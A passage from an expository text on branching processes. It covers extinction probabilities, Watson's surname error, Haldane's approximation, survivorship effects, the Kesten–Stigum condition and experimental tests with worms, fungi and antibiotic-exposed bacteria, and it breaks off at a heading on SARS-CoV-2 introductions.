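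Xia (2025), in *The Branching Process*, works through a subcritical case with made-up data on invasive hornets. A queen leaves no daughter queens with probability 0.5, one with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.2, so the mean is 0.7. The roots of s = f(s) are 1 and 2.5. Since 2.5 cannot be a probability, extinction is certain. The values of q_n start at 0.5, 0.7, 0.808 and 0.873 and approach 1. Subtracting q_{n−1} from q_n gives the probability that the line ends in exactly generation n. Xia uses these probabilities to calculate an average time to extinction of about 2.4 generations.

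For other distributions, a short program saves the algebra:

```python
def extinction(p, steps=1000):
    q = 0.0
    for _ in range(steps):
        q = sum(pj * q**j for j, pj in enumerate(p))
    return q

print(extinction([0.25, 0.25, 0.5]))
```

The result should be 0.5, apart from rounding error. The starting value matters because a program that starts at 1 stays at 1, whatever the offspring distribution. Convergence is slow when the mean is at or very near one. For Watson's population with equal chances of no sons, one or two, the program returns about 0.997 after 1,000 steps, although the true value is 1.

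### Watson's mistake

Watson had found the right equation and had calculated the right sequence, but he chose the wrong root. In his second population, a man has five chances of a son, each of which succeeds with probability 1/4. The mean is 1.25, and the generating function is

f(s) = ((3 + s)/4)^5.

Watson and Galton found that the share of extinct surnames rises from 0 at the start to 0.237 after one generation and 0.533 after ten. Watson reasoned correctly that the limit y of this sequence must satisfy y = ((3 + y)/4)^5, but wrongly concluded "that is where y = 1". The equation has a second root at about 0.553, and the sequence converges to that root, so about 447 of every 1,000 surnames survive for ever.

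Watson's own figures gave him reason to doubt his conclusion. He had noticed that fewer names are lost in each generation, only 6 in a thousand by the tenth. Near the true limit, each generation's losses are about 78% of the previous generation's, so only about 19 more names in the original thousand would die out after the tenth generation. Watson's conclusion required all the remaining 467 to die out.

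He thought the result was obvious in any case, because a lost surname never returns and every generation brings a further chance of loss. Both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow, and Jagers calls Watson and Galton's argument "seductive verbiage". Infinitely many chances of loss can add up to less than 1. For example, 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … adds up to 1/2. The risk to a surviving surname falls as the number of its bearers grows, and in a supercritical population it falls fast enough that some names never die out.

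Watson noticed that his conclusion seemed inconsistent with a male population that grows without limit. He explained that an ever smaller fraction of the original surnames would have an ever larger number of bearers, and Galton reprinted this explanation in *Natural Inheritance* fifteen years later. It describes a population with a mean of exactly one fairly well, except that such a population does not grow on average. At a mean of 1.25, the fraction of surviving names levels off at 0.447.

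Bienaymé's correct answer of 1845 had gone unnoticed, but some readers doubted the result from the start. Jagers describes one of them, Pontus Fahlbeck, a Swedish historian who published a large study of his country's nobility in 1898 and 1902. Fahlbeck understood that single families often die out while the whole population grows, but he saw no reason why all of them must. He could not find the error in the mathematics, so he decided that mathematical necessity was like a current in a closed circuit, which "cannot get out and has no power over reality". Steffensen learned of Watson's paper from the English statistician W. Palin Elderton only after publishing his own solution in Danish. He judged both Watson's solution and Erlang's incomplete.

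It is still easy to make the mistake of stopping at s = 1, which is a root for every offspring distribution and so does not show whether the population will survive. It is safest to calculate the mean number of offspring, m, first and, if m is above one, to keep looking for the smaller root.

### Five populations with the same mean

By the theorem, the mean number of offspring determines whether extinction is certain. When extinction is not certain, the mean is a much weaker guide to its probability. All five distributions in the table have a mean of 1.25.

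| Offspring distribution | Variance | No offspring (p_0) | Extinct by generation 10 | Ever extinct (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Watson's binomial | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Poisson | 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Geometric | 2.81 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Ten offspring with probability 1/8, otherwise none | 10.94 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The geometric distribution is the most convenient of the five. Its generating function is f(s) = 1/(1 + m − ms), and the roots of s = f(s) are 1 and 1/m, so q is 1/m whenever m is above one. Steffensen also found a formula for every generation, which for this distribution becomes

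q_n = (m^n − 1)/(m^(n+1) − 1).

For the Poisson distribution, the equation is s = e^(m(s − 1)), which ordinary algebra cannot solve. Xia solves it with the Lambert W function, which many mathematical software packages include, but applying f repeatedly works just as well. Xia's table of extinction probabilities is useful for comparing the two distributions, but it misprints the geometric values for means of 1.01 and 1.1, which should be 0.990 and 0.909.

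Extinction becomes more likely down the table because each additional offspring reduces the probability that a line dies out by less than the one before. Suppose that the line of any one offspring dies out with probability 1/2. A parent with no offspring has a line that is certain to die out. One offspring reduces the probability from 1 to 1/2, a second reduces it to 1/4, and a third to 1/8. All three add equally to the mean, but the first reduces the probability four times as much as the third. If offspring move from small families to large ones while the mean stays the same, the line is therefore more likely to die out.

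The extinction probability q can change even when the mean number of offspring does not. In the running example, a quarter of the bacteria leave exactly one offspring. If half of these instead leave none and the other half leave two, the mean is still 1.25, but p_0 becomes 3/8 and p_2 becomes 5/8, so q rises from 0.5 to 0.6. In the generating function, the change replaces the s in the term p_1 s with the average of 1 and s², which is larger than s by (1 − s)²/2. The curve between 0 and 1 therefore moves up and meets the diagonal further to the right.

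Sawaya and Klaere (2012), in *Extinction in a branching process*, looked for the offspring distributions with the lowest and highest probability of extinction. For a given mean and maximum number of offspring, the highest probability comes from the "long shot", in which an individual leaves either the maximum number or none. The last row of the table is the long shot with a maximum of ten. If the maximum is 100 and the mean is still 1.25, q rises to about 0.995. But if an individual leaves one offspring with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4, the mean is also 1.25 and the line never dies out. Knowing only that the mean is 1.25 therefore rules out q = 1 but almost no other value.

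Knowing the variance as well as the mean helps, but does not determine the probability of extinction. The modified running example and Watson's binomial both have a variance of 0.9375, but q is 0.6 for the first and 0.553 for the second. Sawaya and Klaere's results indicate that, among distributions with the same mean and variance, those with a longer tail of large families have a lower probability of extinction. This is consistent with the argument about spread, because the variance is fixed here. A few men with three, four or five sons contribute part of the variance in Watson's binomial, so it reaches the same variance with fewer men who have none (24%, compared with 37.5% of the modified bacteria). Sawaya and Klaere's worst-case formula shows that 0.6 is the highest extinction probability possible with this mean and variance.

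The share of individuals without offspring is not a reliable guide to the extinction probability q either. Watson's men are slightly less likely to be childless than the bacteria in the running example, yet their lines are more likely to die out. Finding q exactly requires the whole offspring distribution, but a few summary figures can narrow its range. Sawaya and Klaere compared a binomial and a truncated geometric distribution, both with a mean of 2 and a maximum of 20 offspring. From the averages of X, X², X³ and X⁴, where X is the number of offspring, they bounded q between 0.083 and 0.207 for the binomial and between 0.404 and 0.534 for the geometric. The exact values are 0.181 and 0.499.

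Differences of this size matter for diseases that spread mainly through a few superspreaders. With a mean of 1.25 and a dispersion parameter k of 0.1, the negative binomial distribution gives an extinction probability of about 0.96, compared with 0.63 for the Poisson. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* reports that simulated outbreaks with a low k often died out early. Extinction can be likely even at a much higher mean if offspring are unevenly distributed. Jagers gives a mean of 2 and an extinction probability of 0.75 as realistic figures for human families in historical times, so three in four family lines would die out even though the population doubled every generation.

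## Why a process with a mean above one can still die out early

A mean above one makes growth nearly certain only in a large population, and a new line starts with one individual. In the running example, 1,000 founders leave about 1,250 offspring in total, with a standard deviation of 26, so the next generation is practically certain to be larger. About 250 of the founders leave no offspring, but the larger families of the others more than make up for them. If a single founder leaves no offspring, which happens with probability 1/4, there are no other families to make up for it and the line ends.

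### When the danger passes

Half of all extinctions in the running example happen in the first generation, because p_0 = 0.25 is half of the extinction probability q = 0.5. About 90% happen within five generations and 98% within ten. The table follows from the values of q_n.

| Generation | Share of all extinctions | Risk in this generation for a line that has lasted until then | Risk of ever dying out for a line that outlasts it |
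|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 2 | 19% | 13% | 24% |
| 3 | 10% | 8% | 17% |
| 4 | 6% | 5% | 13% |
| 5 | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2% |

The risk falls because surviving lines tend to grow, and a line with k members dies out with probability q^k. In the running example, the risk is 1/2 for a line with one member, 1/4 with two, and about 3% with five. Of the lines that survive the first generation, one-third have one member and two-thirds have two, so their average risk is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/3, as in the table. The risk depends only on a line's current size, so a line that is back to one member after ten generations has a 50% risk again.

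The formula q^k also applies to a population with k founders. Ten founders cut the risk of extinction in the running example from 0.5 to 0.5^10, or about 0.001, although their offspring distribution is no better than before. To bring the risk down to a chosen level r, the number of founders must be at least

k = ln r / ln q.

To keep the risk of extinction at or below 5%, a population needs five founders in the running example. It needs 14 under the geometric distribution with the same mean of 1.25, where q = 0.8, and 58 under the long-shot distribution with a maximum of ten offspring.

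The rule also holds for founders that arrive at different times, as long as their lines are independent. If one frost would kill all ten, their chance of dying out is closer to that of one founder than that of ten independent founders.

### Survival when the mean is just above one

The equation for q rarely has a simple solution, but there is a good approximation when the mean is only slightly above one. Write u = 1 − q for the survival probability, which is then small. The equation q = f(q) becomes 1 − u = f(1 − u), and expanding f around 1 gives

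f(1 − u) ≈ 1 − mu + f''(1)u²/2.

Here f''(1) is the second derivative of f at 1, which is 2p_2 + 6p_3 + 12p_4 + …. It is the average of X(X − 1), where X is the number of offspring, and it equals σ² + m² − m. Setting the right-hand side equal to 1 − u, cancelling the 1s and dividing by u leaves

u ≈ 2(m − 1)/f''(1).

When m is close to one, m² − m is close to zero and f''(1) is close to σ², so

1 − q ≈ 2(m − 1)/σ².

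Suppose that a parent has j offspring and that the line of each survives independently with a small probability u. Adding these probabilities gives the first term of the expansion, ju, but this double-counts the cases in which two lines survive. The second term corrects for this. There are j(j − 1)/2 pairs of offspring, and both lines of a pair survive with probability u², so the parent's line survives with a probability of about ju − j(j − 1)u²/2. Averaging over j and setting the result equal to u gives the equation above. A large variance makes survival less likely because more of the offspring are in large families, where several lines are more likely to survive even though the parent's line needs only one.

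*The Probability of Fixation of a Slightly Advantageous Allele*, a CSHL Press supplement to a textbook on evolution, derives the approximation in much the same way. It notes that the survival probability now depends on the variance of the offspring distribution but not otherwise on its shape, which is useful to biologists because they seldom know the shape.

### Haldane's 2s

The most famous example is Haldane's 1927 analysis of a new mutation in a large population. Carriers leave a Poisson number of offspring with mean 1 + s, where s is the mutation's selective advantage, while other individuals leave one on average. When s is small, the variance σ² is also close to one, and the mutation survives with probability about 2s.

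Haldane was extending Fisher's work, which Charlesworth (2022) describes in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*. Fisher had found that even a mutation with a 10% advantage is lost in its first generation with probability 0.33. The probability that it is ever lost is about 0.82. Because chance decides which of several useful mutations survive, populations under the same pressure can adapt in different ways. Charlesworth gives human resistance to malaria as an example.

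The table compares Haldane's approximation with the exact survival probability for Poisson offspring.

| Mean | Exact survival probability | Haldane's 2s | 2(m − 1)/f''(1) | Founders for 95% safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 151 |
| 1.05 | 0.094 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 31 |
| 1.1 | 0.176 | 0.20 | 0.165 | 16 |
| 1.25 | 0.371 | 0.50 | 0.320 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 0.583 | 1.00 | 0.444 | 4 |
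| 2 | 0.797 | 2.00 | 0.500 | 2 |

At a mean of 1.01, a mutation would have to arise about 50 times, on average, before one copy founded a lasting line. Near the threshold, a 95% chance that at least one line survives takes roughly 1.5σ²/(m − 1) founders, so halving m − 1 doubles the number needed. More uneven reproduction also raises it. If offspring numbers follow a negative binomial distribution with a dispersion parameter of 0.1, a mean of 1.01 requires more than 1,600 founders.

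### Where the approximation fails

Haldane's formula fails most obviously at larger means. It makes survival certain at a mean of 1.5, where the true probability is 0.58, and gives an impossible probability of 2 at a mean of 2. The running example is also too far above the threshold for 2(m − 1)/σ² to be accurate, since it gives a survival probability of 0.73 instead of 0.5. The whole error comes from replacing f''(1) with σ². When no individual leaves more than two offspring, the expansion of f stops at u², so 2(m − 1)/f''(1) is exact. Here f''(1) = 1, and the formula gives 2 × 0.25/1 = 0.5.

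For larger families, 2(m − 1)/f''(1) is too low, but never too high, because the part of the expansion that it leaves out can only reduce f(1 − u). Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, uses it as a simple lower bound and also calculates more terms for the Poisson distribution:

1 − q = 2s − 8s²/3 + 28s³/9 − …

At s = 0.1 the first three terms give 0.1764, and the exact value is 0.1761. So 2s is slightly too high for Poisson offspring, but it can be too low for other distributions. In one of Bürger's examples, p_0 = 1/2 − 2s, p_1 = 3s and p_2 = 1/2 − s. The mean is 1 + s, the variance approaches 1 as s shrinks, and the survival probability is 2s/(1 − 2s), which is more than 2s.

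Very large families can cause a less obvious failure of the approximation, even when the mean is close to one. Suppose that individuals leave either no offspring or two, with equal probability, except that one individual in a million leaves 10,000. The mean is about 1.01 and the variance is about 101, so the approximation gives a survival probability of 0.0002. The true value is about 0.0014, seven times higher. The rare giant families account for almost all of the variance, and the approximation subtracts far too much for cases where more than one sibling's line survives. A family of 5,000 is already almost certain to found a lasting line, so doubling it to 10,000 barely changes the chance of survival.

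A proof of the approximation therefore needs a condition that excludes such tails. In *Asymptotic rates of growth of the extinction probability of a mutant gene* (1992), Hoppe extended Haldane's result from the Poisson to general offspring distributions, provided that f'' converges uniformly to a non-zero limit as the mean approaches one. Hoppe also gave counter-examples. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (2020) instead requires the average of X³ to stay bounded, which is easier to check.

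A Poisson distribution can overstate the chance of survival. Women who die young have few children or none, so lifetime numbers of children vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, even if the numbers at each age are Poisson. *Probability of survival of a mutant gene in an age-structured population* calculates the effect using figures for an 1830 cohort of French women. At a mean of 1.02, a mutation survives only about 60% as often as in the simple Poisson model. The general formula with σ² accounts for this if σ² is the variance in the lifetime number of children.

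Finally, real populations are finite. Once a mutation is common, its carriers compete mainly with one another and no longer reproduce independently. This has little effect on the mutation's chance of survival, because most losses happen while it is rare. Bürger compared the branching process with a standard genetic model that has a fixed population size. With a 10% advantage, a single mutation takes over a population of 1,000 with probability 0.1761, which matches the Poisson survival probability to four decimal places. For a population of 100, the probability is 0.1758.

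The match fails for very weak advantages, as the blog post *couple of notes on fixation prob. of beneficial allele* explains. A mutation in an infinite population has to escape loss forever, but in a finite population it only has to spread to everybody, after which it has no competitor left. If s times the population size is around one, a mutation takes over with probability slightly above 2s, and even a harmful mutation has some chance of taking over.

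### The lines that die out

The subcritical process formed by the lines that die out is easy to derive. A founder leaves j offspring, all of whose lines die out, with probability p_j q^j. Dividing by q, the probability that the founder's line dies out at all, gives the offspring distribution of founders whose lines are doomed:

p_j q^j / q = p_j q^(j−1).

In the running example, the original probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives the mean of 0.75 found earlier.

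The founder's descendants follow the same distribution. Jagers and Lagerås (2007), in *Supercritical general branching processes conditioned on extinction are subcritical*, give the reason in words. If a woman's line is going to die out, she can have only daughters whose lines will also die out. In every other respect her life is independent of other people's. The doomed lines therefore form a branching process, and its generating function is

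p_0/q + p_1 s + p_2 q s² + … = f(qs)/q.

On the graph of f, this is the part of the curve to the left of q. As *Decomposition of supercritical linear-fractional branching processes* (2012) illustrates, one can enlarge the square between 0 and q until it fills the unit square, which moves the point where the curve crosses the diagonal to the top right corner. Enlarging both axes equally leaves slopes unchanged, so the mean of the new process is f'(q), the slope of the original curve at q. The curve passes from above the diagonal to below it at q, so this slope is less than one and the new process is subcritical.

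If the number of offspring per individual is Poisson with mean m, then in the lines that die out it is also Poisson, with mean mq, where q is the extinction probability. This mean is 0.91 when m is 1.1, and 0.41 when m is 2. Bürger shows that when m is 1 + s for small positive s, the mean in the lines that die out is close to 1 − s for any offspring distribution. For example, it is about 0.99 when m is 1.01.

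Lines that die out therefore tend to do so sooner when the mean is higher. For Poisson offspring, Xia finds that they last 4.1 generations on average when the mean is 1.1 but only 1.5 when it is 2. In the running example the average is about 2.6. With a high mean, a line either dies out early or soon grows so large that it is unlikely to die out. When the mean is only just above one, the risk of extinction lasts much longer. Bürger estimates that it takes about (1/s) ln(1 + 1/ε) generations for the proportion of lines still alive to come within a fraction ε of its final value. For a mean of 1.01 and ε = 0.1, that is about 240 generations.

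If a line in the running example dies out, its family tree has exactly the same probabilities as a tree from a population with a mean of 0.75. So if the only evidence is one extinct line, no statistical method can tell a declining population from a growing one that died out by chance.

Jagers and Lagerås proved that the result still holds when individuals reproduce at different ages and their life spans depend on how they reproduce. Conditioning on extinction then changes more than the distribution of offspring numbers. For example, if long-lived individuals tend to have more offspring, individuals in lines that die out have shorter lives on average.

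### The lines that survive

The average size of generation n over all lines is m^n. Extinct lines contribute nothing to it, so the lines that are still alive must average

m^n / (1 − q_n).

The average size among surviving populations is the overall mean divided by the probability of survival. In generation 10 of the running example, this is 9.3/0.511, which explains the average of 18.2 among surviving simulation runs. The same rule applies to Fisher's estimate that a mutation with no advantage had a 2% chance of lasting 100 generations and would then have 50 copies on average. With a mean of one offspring, the average over all such mutations, including those that die out, stays at 1 copy, so the average among survivors is 1/0.02, or 50.

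Anybody who sees only surviving lines will overestimate how fast they grow. A line that starts with one member and has 18.2 after ten generations appears to have grown by 34% per generation, although the true figure is 25%. Most of the excess comes at the beginning. To see this, divide the lines in the running example into those that will die out and those that will survive for ever. Each group contains half of all lines. The doomed lines average 0.75^n members in generation n, and the overall average is 1.25^n, so the lasting lines must average

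2 × 1.25^n − 0.75^n.

This is 1 for the founder, 1.75 in generation 1, 2.56 in generation 2 and 3.48 in generation 3. The lasting lines grow by 75% in the first generation, 46% in the second and 36% in the third, and growth falls to 25% by generation 10, even though each individual's odds stay the same throughout. The founder of a lasting line must leave at least one offspring, so the line's survival is good evidence that the founder was lucky. In a later generation with hundreds of members, survival requires only that some of them do well.

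Biologists see this effect when they reconstruct family trees from the species or viruses that exist today. *Exact and efficient phylodynamic simulation from arbitrarily large populations* (2024) calls it the "push of the past", meaning that birth rates in the reconstructed tree are higher in the distant past than in the present purely because of survivorship.

More detailed records do not remove the problem. *Likelihood-based inference for birth-death processes with composite birth mechanisms* (2026) tested this with 200 simulated epidemics in a population of 100, where people could catch the disease in more than one way. All 200 epidemics had lasted until a fixed time. Estimates that ignored this selection for survival were visibly biased, even when the data showed how each infection had happened. The remedy is to replace the ordinary probability of the data with its probability given survival.

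Even a line that survives for ever contains many individuals whose own lines will die out. Call an individual lasting if its line never dies out. In the running example, a lasting individual has one lasting offspring with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/4. The mean number of lasting offspring is still 1.25, but there is always at least one. Lasting individuals correspond to the part of the graph to the right of q, enlarged in the same way as the part to the left. In a large generation, about half of all members are not lasting, since each has a 50% chance of founding a line that dies out.

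### Why early luck lasts

Surviving lines settle down to the same growth rate but not to the same size. To compare them, divide the size of each generation by its expected size:

W_n = Z_n / m^n.

Let Z_n be the size of generation n, m the mean number of offspring per individual, and W_n = Z_n / m^n. Given Z_n, the expected size of the next generation is m Z_n, so the expected value of W_{n+1} is m Z_n / m^(n+1), which equals W_n. A sequence whose expected next value equals its current value, whatever has happened so far, is called a martingale. A martingale that cannot become negative converges with probability 1, so W_n approaches a limit, W. If W is above zero, the size of a distant generation n is roughly W m^n.

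W_n settles down because the ratio of one generation's size to that of the one before varies less when the earlier generation is large. In the running example, this ratio has a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83/√Z_n, where Z_n is the size of the earlier generation. The standard deviation is 0.41 for a generation of four, 0.08 for a generation of 100 and 0.008 for a generation of 10,000. The variance of W_n is 2.2 × (1 − 0.8^n), so almost half of the eventual variance has arisen by generation 3, and 89% by generation 10.

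Lyons, Pemantle and Peres, in *Conceptual Proofs of L log L Criteria*, use an equation that makes the effect of early luck explicit. Each of the founder's offspring starts a line with its own limit, W^(1), W^(2) and so on, and these limits are independent of one another. Adding up the lines gives

W = (W^(1) + W^(2) + … + W^(Z_1)) / m.

A founder with two offspring has two limits to add, and a founder with one offspring has only one, so the first line will be twice as large on average in every later generation. Nothing in the process helps the smaller line catch up. Suppose one line in the running example has four members in generation 2 and another has one. Both then grow by an expected 25% per generation, so the first keeps its fourfold lead on average, which equals about six generations of expected growth.

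Surviving lines can differ greatly in size. W is zero for lines that die out. Its average over all lines is one in the running example, so the surviving half must average two. Bürger notes that W is often approximately exponentially distributed among survivors, and exactly so when the offspring distribution is geometric. Under an exponential distribution, one surviving line in ten exceeds 2.3 times the survivors' average, and one in ten falls below 0.11 times that average. These lines differ in size by a factor of more than 20, although their members have the same offspring distribution. Geneticists use W to model the spread of a useful mutation as steady growth from a random starting size, which accounts for all of the early luck.

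Luck has much less effect on the long-run growth rate. Taking logarithms of Z_n ≈ W m^n and dividing by n gives

(ln Z_n)/n ≈ ln m + (ln W)/n.

The last term shrinks as n grows, so even a very lucky line eventually gives a good estimate of m. But over ten generations, a line with W = 2 still appears to have grown by about 34% per generation.

### The Kesten–Stigum condition

W can be zero even in lines that survive. Lyons and colleagues show that W is either above zero for practically every surviving line or zero for all lines. W is zero for a line exactly when it is zero for the lines of all the founder's offspring, so the probability that W = 0 satisfies s = f(s), just as the extinction probability does. The probability that W = 0 must therefore be either q, which gives the first case, or 1, which gives the second.

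Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum found the condition that separates the two cases in 1966. For a finite mean m above one, W is above zero in surviving lines if and only if the sum

p_2 × 2 ln 2 + p_3 × 3 ln 3 + p_4 × 4 ln 4 + …

is finite. In that case the average of W is also one, and *Size-biased branching population measures and the multi-type x log x condition* (2010) describes the process as growing "as its mean". If the sum is infinite, W is zero for every line. The average of Z_n/m^n still equals one in each generation, but ever rarer and ever larger lines account for it, and any particular line eventually falls behind m^n.

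The logarithm comes from looking at families from the children's side. A child picked at random is more likely to come from a large family, because large families have more children to pick. It comes from a family of j with probability j p_j / m, which statisticians call the size-biased distribution. Lyons and colleagues build a special tree with this distribution in four steps:

1. Give the founder a size-biased number of offspring.
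2. Pick one of the offspring at random and give it a size-biased number of offspring too. Repeat this for ever, so that the picked individuals form an endless chain of descent.
3. Let each of their brothers and sisters start an ordinary line. The effect is the same as if a random number of immigrants joined the population in each generation.
4. Compare the tree's growth with m^n. If Y_k immigrants arrive in generation k, their descendants add about Y_k/m^k to W.

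W is finite in this tree if the terms Y_k/m^k have a finite sum, and infinite if Y_k keeps outgrowing the powers m^k. Y_k outgrows these powers when its logarithm is large, and the outcome depends on whether ln Y has a finite average under the size-biased distribution. That average is finite exactly when the Kesten–Stigum sum is.

We can use the special tree to study the original process because any given first n generations are W_n times as likely in the special tree as in the original. If W is finite in the special tree, it has mean one in the original process. If W is infinite in the special tree, all of the probability has moved to trees in which W_n grows without bound, which the original process produces with probability zero. W is then zero in the original process.

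Distributions that fail the condition are fairly unusual. For example, if p_j is proportional to 1/(j² (ln j)²) for large j, the mean is finite but the Kesten–Stigum sum is not. Any distribution with a finite variance satisfies the condition, including any with a maximum family size. Even when the condition fails, Lyons and colleagues note that (ln Z_n)/n still approaches ln m in every surviving line, so m remains the long-run growth factor.

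## Surnames, worms, microbes and reactors as tests of early extinction

To test the predicted extinction probability q, a study must measure the offspring distribution, from which q is calculated, and separately count how many lines die out. Few studies do both. It is easier to test whether extinction becomes rarer when a population has more founders, or when its members reproduce more successfully.

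### Surnames

In 1931 the American statistician Alfred Lotka calculated the extinction probability of a family line from data on white men in the United States in 1920. Hermisson's *Noble Names, Branching Processes, and Fixation Probabilities* gives the result as 0.82. Lotka's calculation is generally recognised as the first to apply the standard theory to a specific population, according to Hull's *A reconsideration of Lotka's extinction probability using a bisexual branching process* (2016).

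Lotka's extinction probability of 0.82 is compatible with steady growth, since it corresponds to a mean of 1.10 sons per man if the number of sons is Poisson and 1.22 if it is geometric. It applies only to a surname with a single bearer. If 20 unrelated men share a name, the chance that all their lines die out is 0.82^20, or about 2%, so Lotka's figure does not mean that 82% of American surnames were going to disappear.

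Lotka's result is a weak test of the theory because he calculated it from family sizes instead of counting lost names. He also assumed that men would keep having sons at the 1920 rate forever, though Bienaymé had already thought it implausible that any rate would stay constant forever. Hull revisited the problem with a two-sex model, in which couples reproduce instead of individual men.

Jagers's figures for human populations in historical times, a mean of 2 and an extinction probability of 0.75, require very uneven family sizes. A geometric distribution with the same mean gives an extinction probability of only 0.5. Jagers does not give the data behind his figures, but he does describe a surviving line. In 2008 he read in the *China Daily* that a 77th-generation descendant of Confucius had died in Taiwan, still bearing the family name. Three surnames cover about 30% of China's population,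 and half of all Koreans are called Kim, Lee or Park. This concentration would be expected if most lines died out while a few grew enormously, but it could also come from people adopting common surnames.

### Worms and a fungus

In *An experimental test on the probability of extinction of new genetic variants* (2013), Chelo, Nédli and colleagues tested Haldane's claim that most useful mutations are lost by chance. They wrote that nobody had tested it before. They added a few nematode worms (*Caenorhabditis elegans*) of one inbred line to populations of about 1,000 worms of another. The worms within a line were genetically almost identical, so it is reasonable to assume they all had the same offspring distribution.

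Chelo describes the method in *Experimental determination of invasive fitness in Caenorhabditis elegans*. The invaders carry a gene that makes them glow green, so the experimenter can count them under a microscope. The experimenter keeps the worms in the same conditions for two generations to remove any effects of frozen storage, then picks up the invaders one at a time so that the number of founders is known exactly. All the worms reproduce at the same time, and their offspring replace them, as in the Galton–Watson model.

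Green worms persisted more often in populations that started with five than in those that started with two, according to The Molecular Ecologist's *The "sieve" of selection—and of scientific discovery* (2014). The theory predicts a large difference. If each worm's line died out with probability 0.8, green worms would disappear from 64% of populations with two founders but only 33% of those with five. Chelo and colleagues also found that green worms less fit than the residents died out more often than fitter ones.

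The Molecular Ecologist questioned whether such a tightly controlled experiment, in which even the generations were kept separate, is any better than a computer simulation. The experiment could not have shown what happens when generations overlap. But the experimenters did not control how many offspring each worm left or make the worms reproduce independently, and a simulation would have had to assume both.

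The method is less suitable for checking the exact extinction probability, because it estimates the invaders' fitness from the same experiment. A computer simulates the invasion with many possible fitness advantages and selects the one that best reproduces the observed counts, including the extinctions. Chelo found that 30 populations were enough for accurate estimates. With ten populations, the estimates for advantages below 10% were too low, because a line that dies out early always fits best with a small or negative advantage.

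Handling may also harm the invaders, because the experimenter picks them up individually but transfers the residents in liquid. Any damage would mainly affect the first generation, when a small line is most vulnerable. The green marker could affect fitness too. One remedy is to repeat the experiment with the marker in the other line and average the two results.

In a standard genetic model, invaders that succeed at first should eventually either take over the population or disappear. Chelo and colleagues found that they could instead persist alongside the residents once they made up an intermediate share of the population. This does not contradict the results on early extinction, which concern invaders while they are still rare. A line that does well when rare may do badly when common, and Chelo and colleagues note that the best invader could even be the worst at resisting invasion.

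Gifford and colleagues ran a similar test on the fungus *Aspergillus nidulans*, in *Model and test in a fungus of the probability that beneficial mutations survive drift*. They introduced 11 adapted strains into wild-type populations of different densities. Fitter strains survived more often, and all strains did worse in denser populations, as their model of colony growth had predicted. Unlike the worm experimenters, they did not know exactly how many invaders each population had received, so they had to allow for this in the analysis.

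### Single bacteria under an antibiotic

With bacteria, researchers can watch hundreds of small populations at once. In *Stochastic bacterial population dynamics restrict the establishment of antibiotic resistance*, Alexander and MacLean (2020) measured how often a single resistant cell of the pathogen *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* founds a population in the presence of an antibiotic.

Doctors and biologists usually describe resistance by the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest dose that prevents growth in a standard test starting with about 100,000 cells. Alexander and MacLean instead diluted their cultures until the average number of cells per sample ranged from less than one to about three. They filled 96 small wells for each condition and checked after three days which had turned cloudy with bacteria. Some wells received no cells and others several, so they used a Poisson distribution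 for the number of cells per well to calculate the chance that a single cell's descendants would make a well cloudy. They expressed this chance relative to the chance without the antibiotic.

The table shows the results for streptomycin, along with a separate experiment that started each culture with about 100 cells.

| Dose as a share of the MIC | Relative chance that one cell founds a population | Cultures that grew from about 100 cells |
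|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | No detectable reduction | 48 of 48 |
| 1/16 | 55–73% | 48 of 48 |
| 1/8 | 3–5% | 15 of 60 |

At one-eighth of the MIC, a dose at which 100,000 cells would reliably grow, nearly all single cells failed. The founder rule explains the difference. If a well receives N cells on average and each founds a population independently with probability p, the well shows growth with probability

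1 − e^(−Np).

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000. A single cell will almost certainly fail, but among 100,000 cells ten will succeed on average, so the culture will almost certainly grow.

Alexander and MacLean tested this formula with starting numbers that spanned about three orders of magnitude. One value of p for each dose was enough to fit the results. They also varied the volume of liquid separately from the number of cells, and found that the results depended on the number of cells rather than their density. This is good evidence that the cells succeeded or failed independently, at least at these low densities.

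The exact percentages are less certain. If p were 3–5% at one-eighth of the MIC, about 95–99% of the cultures with 100 cells should have grown, but only 25% did, which corresponds to a p of about 0.3%. Success falls so steeply around this dose that a small difference in conditions between the experiments might explain the gap.

These experiments also do not test the extinction equation s = f(s), because the cells' prospects changed over time. In the 100-cell cultures at one-eighth of the MIC, the number of living cells fell at first, so the average cell was not replacing itself, and growth took at least seven hours to start. The founder rule can still hold, since it requires only that founders act independently and have the same chance of success.

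Alexander and MacLean could not tell why particular cells succeeded. Some may have started in a more favourable state, for instance with a more active resistance gene. In that case, p is an average over cells with different chances of success, and some of the apparent randomness in division and death is due to differences between the founding cells.

They repeated the single-cell experiment with another antibiotic, meropenem, and a strain resistant to it. About 5% of cells succeeded at one-eighth of the MIC and none at one-quarter. *Stochastic establishment of β-lactam-resistant Escherichia coli mutants reveals conditions for collective resistance* reports the same pattern in four strains of another species, with 285 wells for each combination of strain, dose and starting number. The chance of success fell nearly to zero well below the MIC, and the effect was stronger in the more resistant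 strains.

Independence no longer held when Alexander and MacLean added a dense population of non-resistant bacteria. At one-eighth of the streptomycin MIC, these bacteria raised a resistant cell's chance of establishing itself from almost zero to 65%, perhaps by absorbing some of the drug. Without streptomycin, they lowered that chance, and no resistant cell established itself.

Antibiotic doses below the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC) might stop resistance through chance extinction while resistant cells are still rare. However, *Antibiotic-induced population fluctuations and stochastic clearance of bacteria* points out that nobody can predict whether a particular population will die out at such a dose.

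### Introductions of SARS-CoV-2

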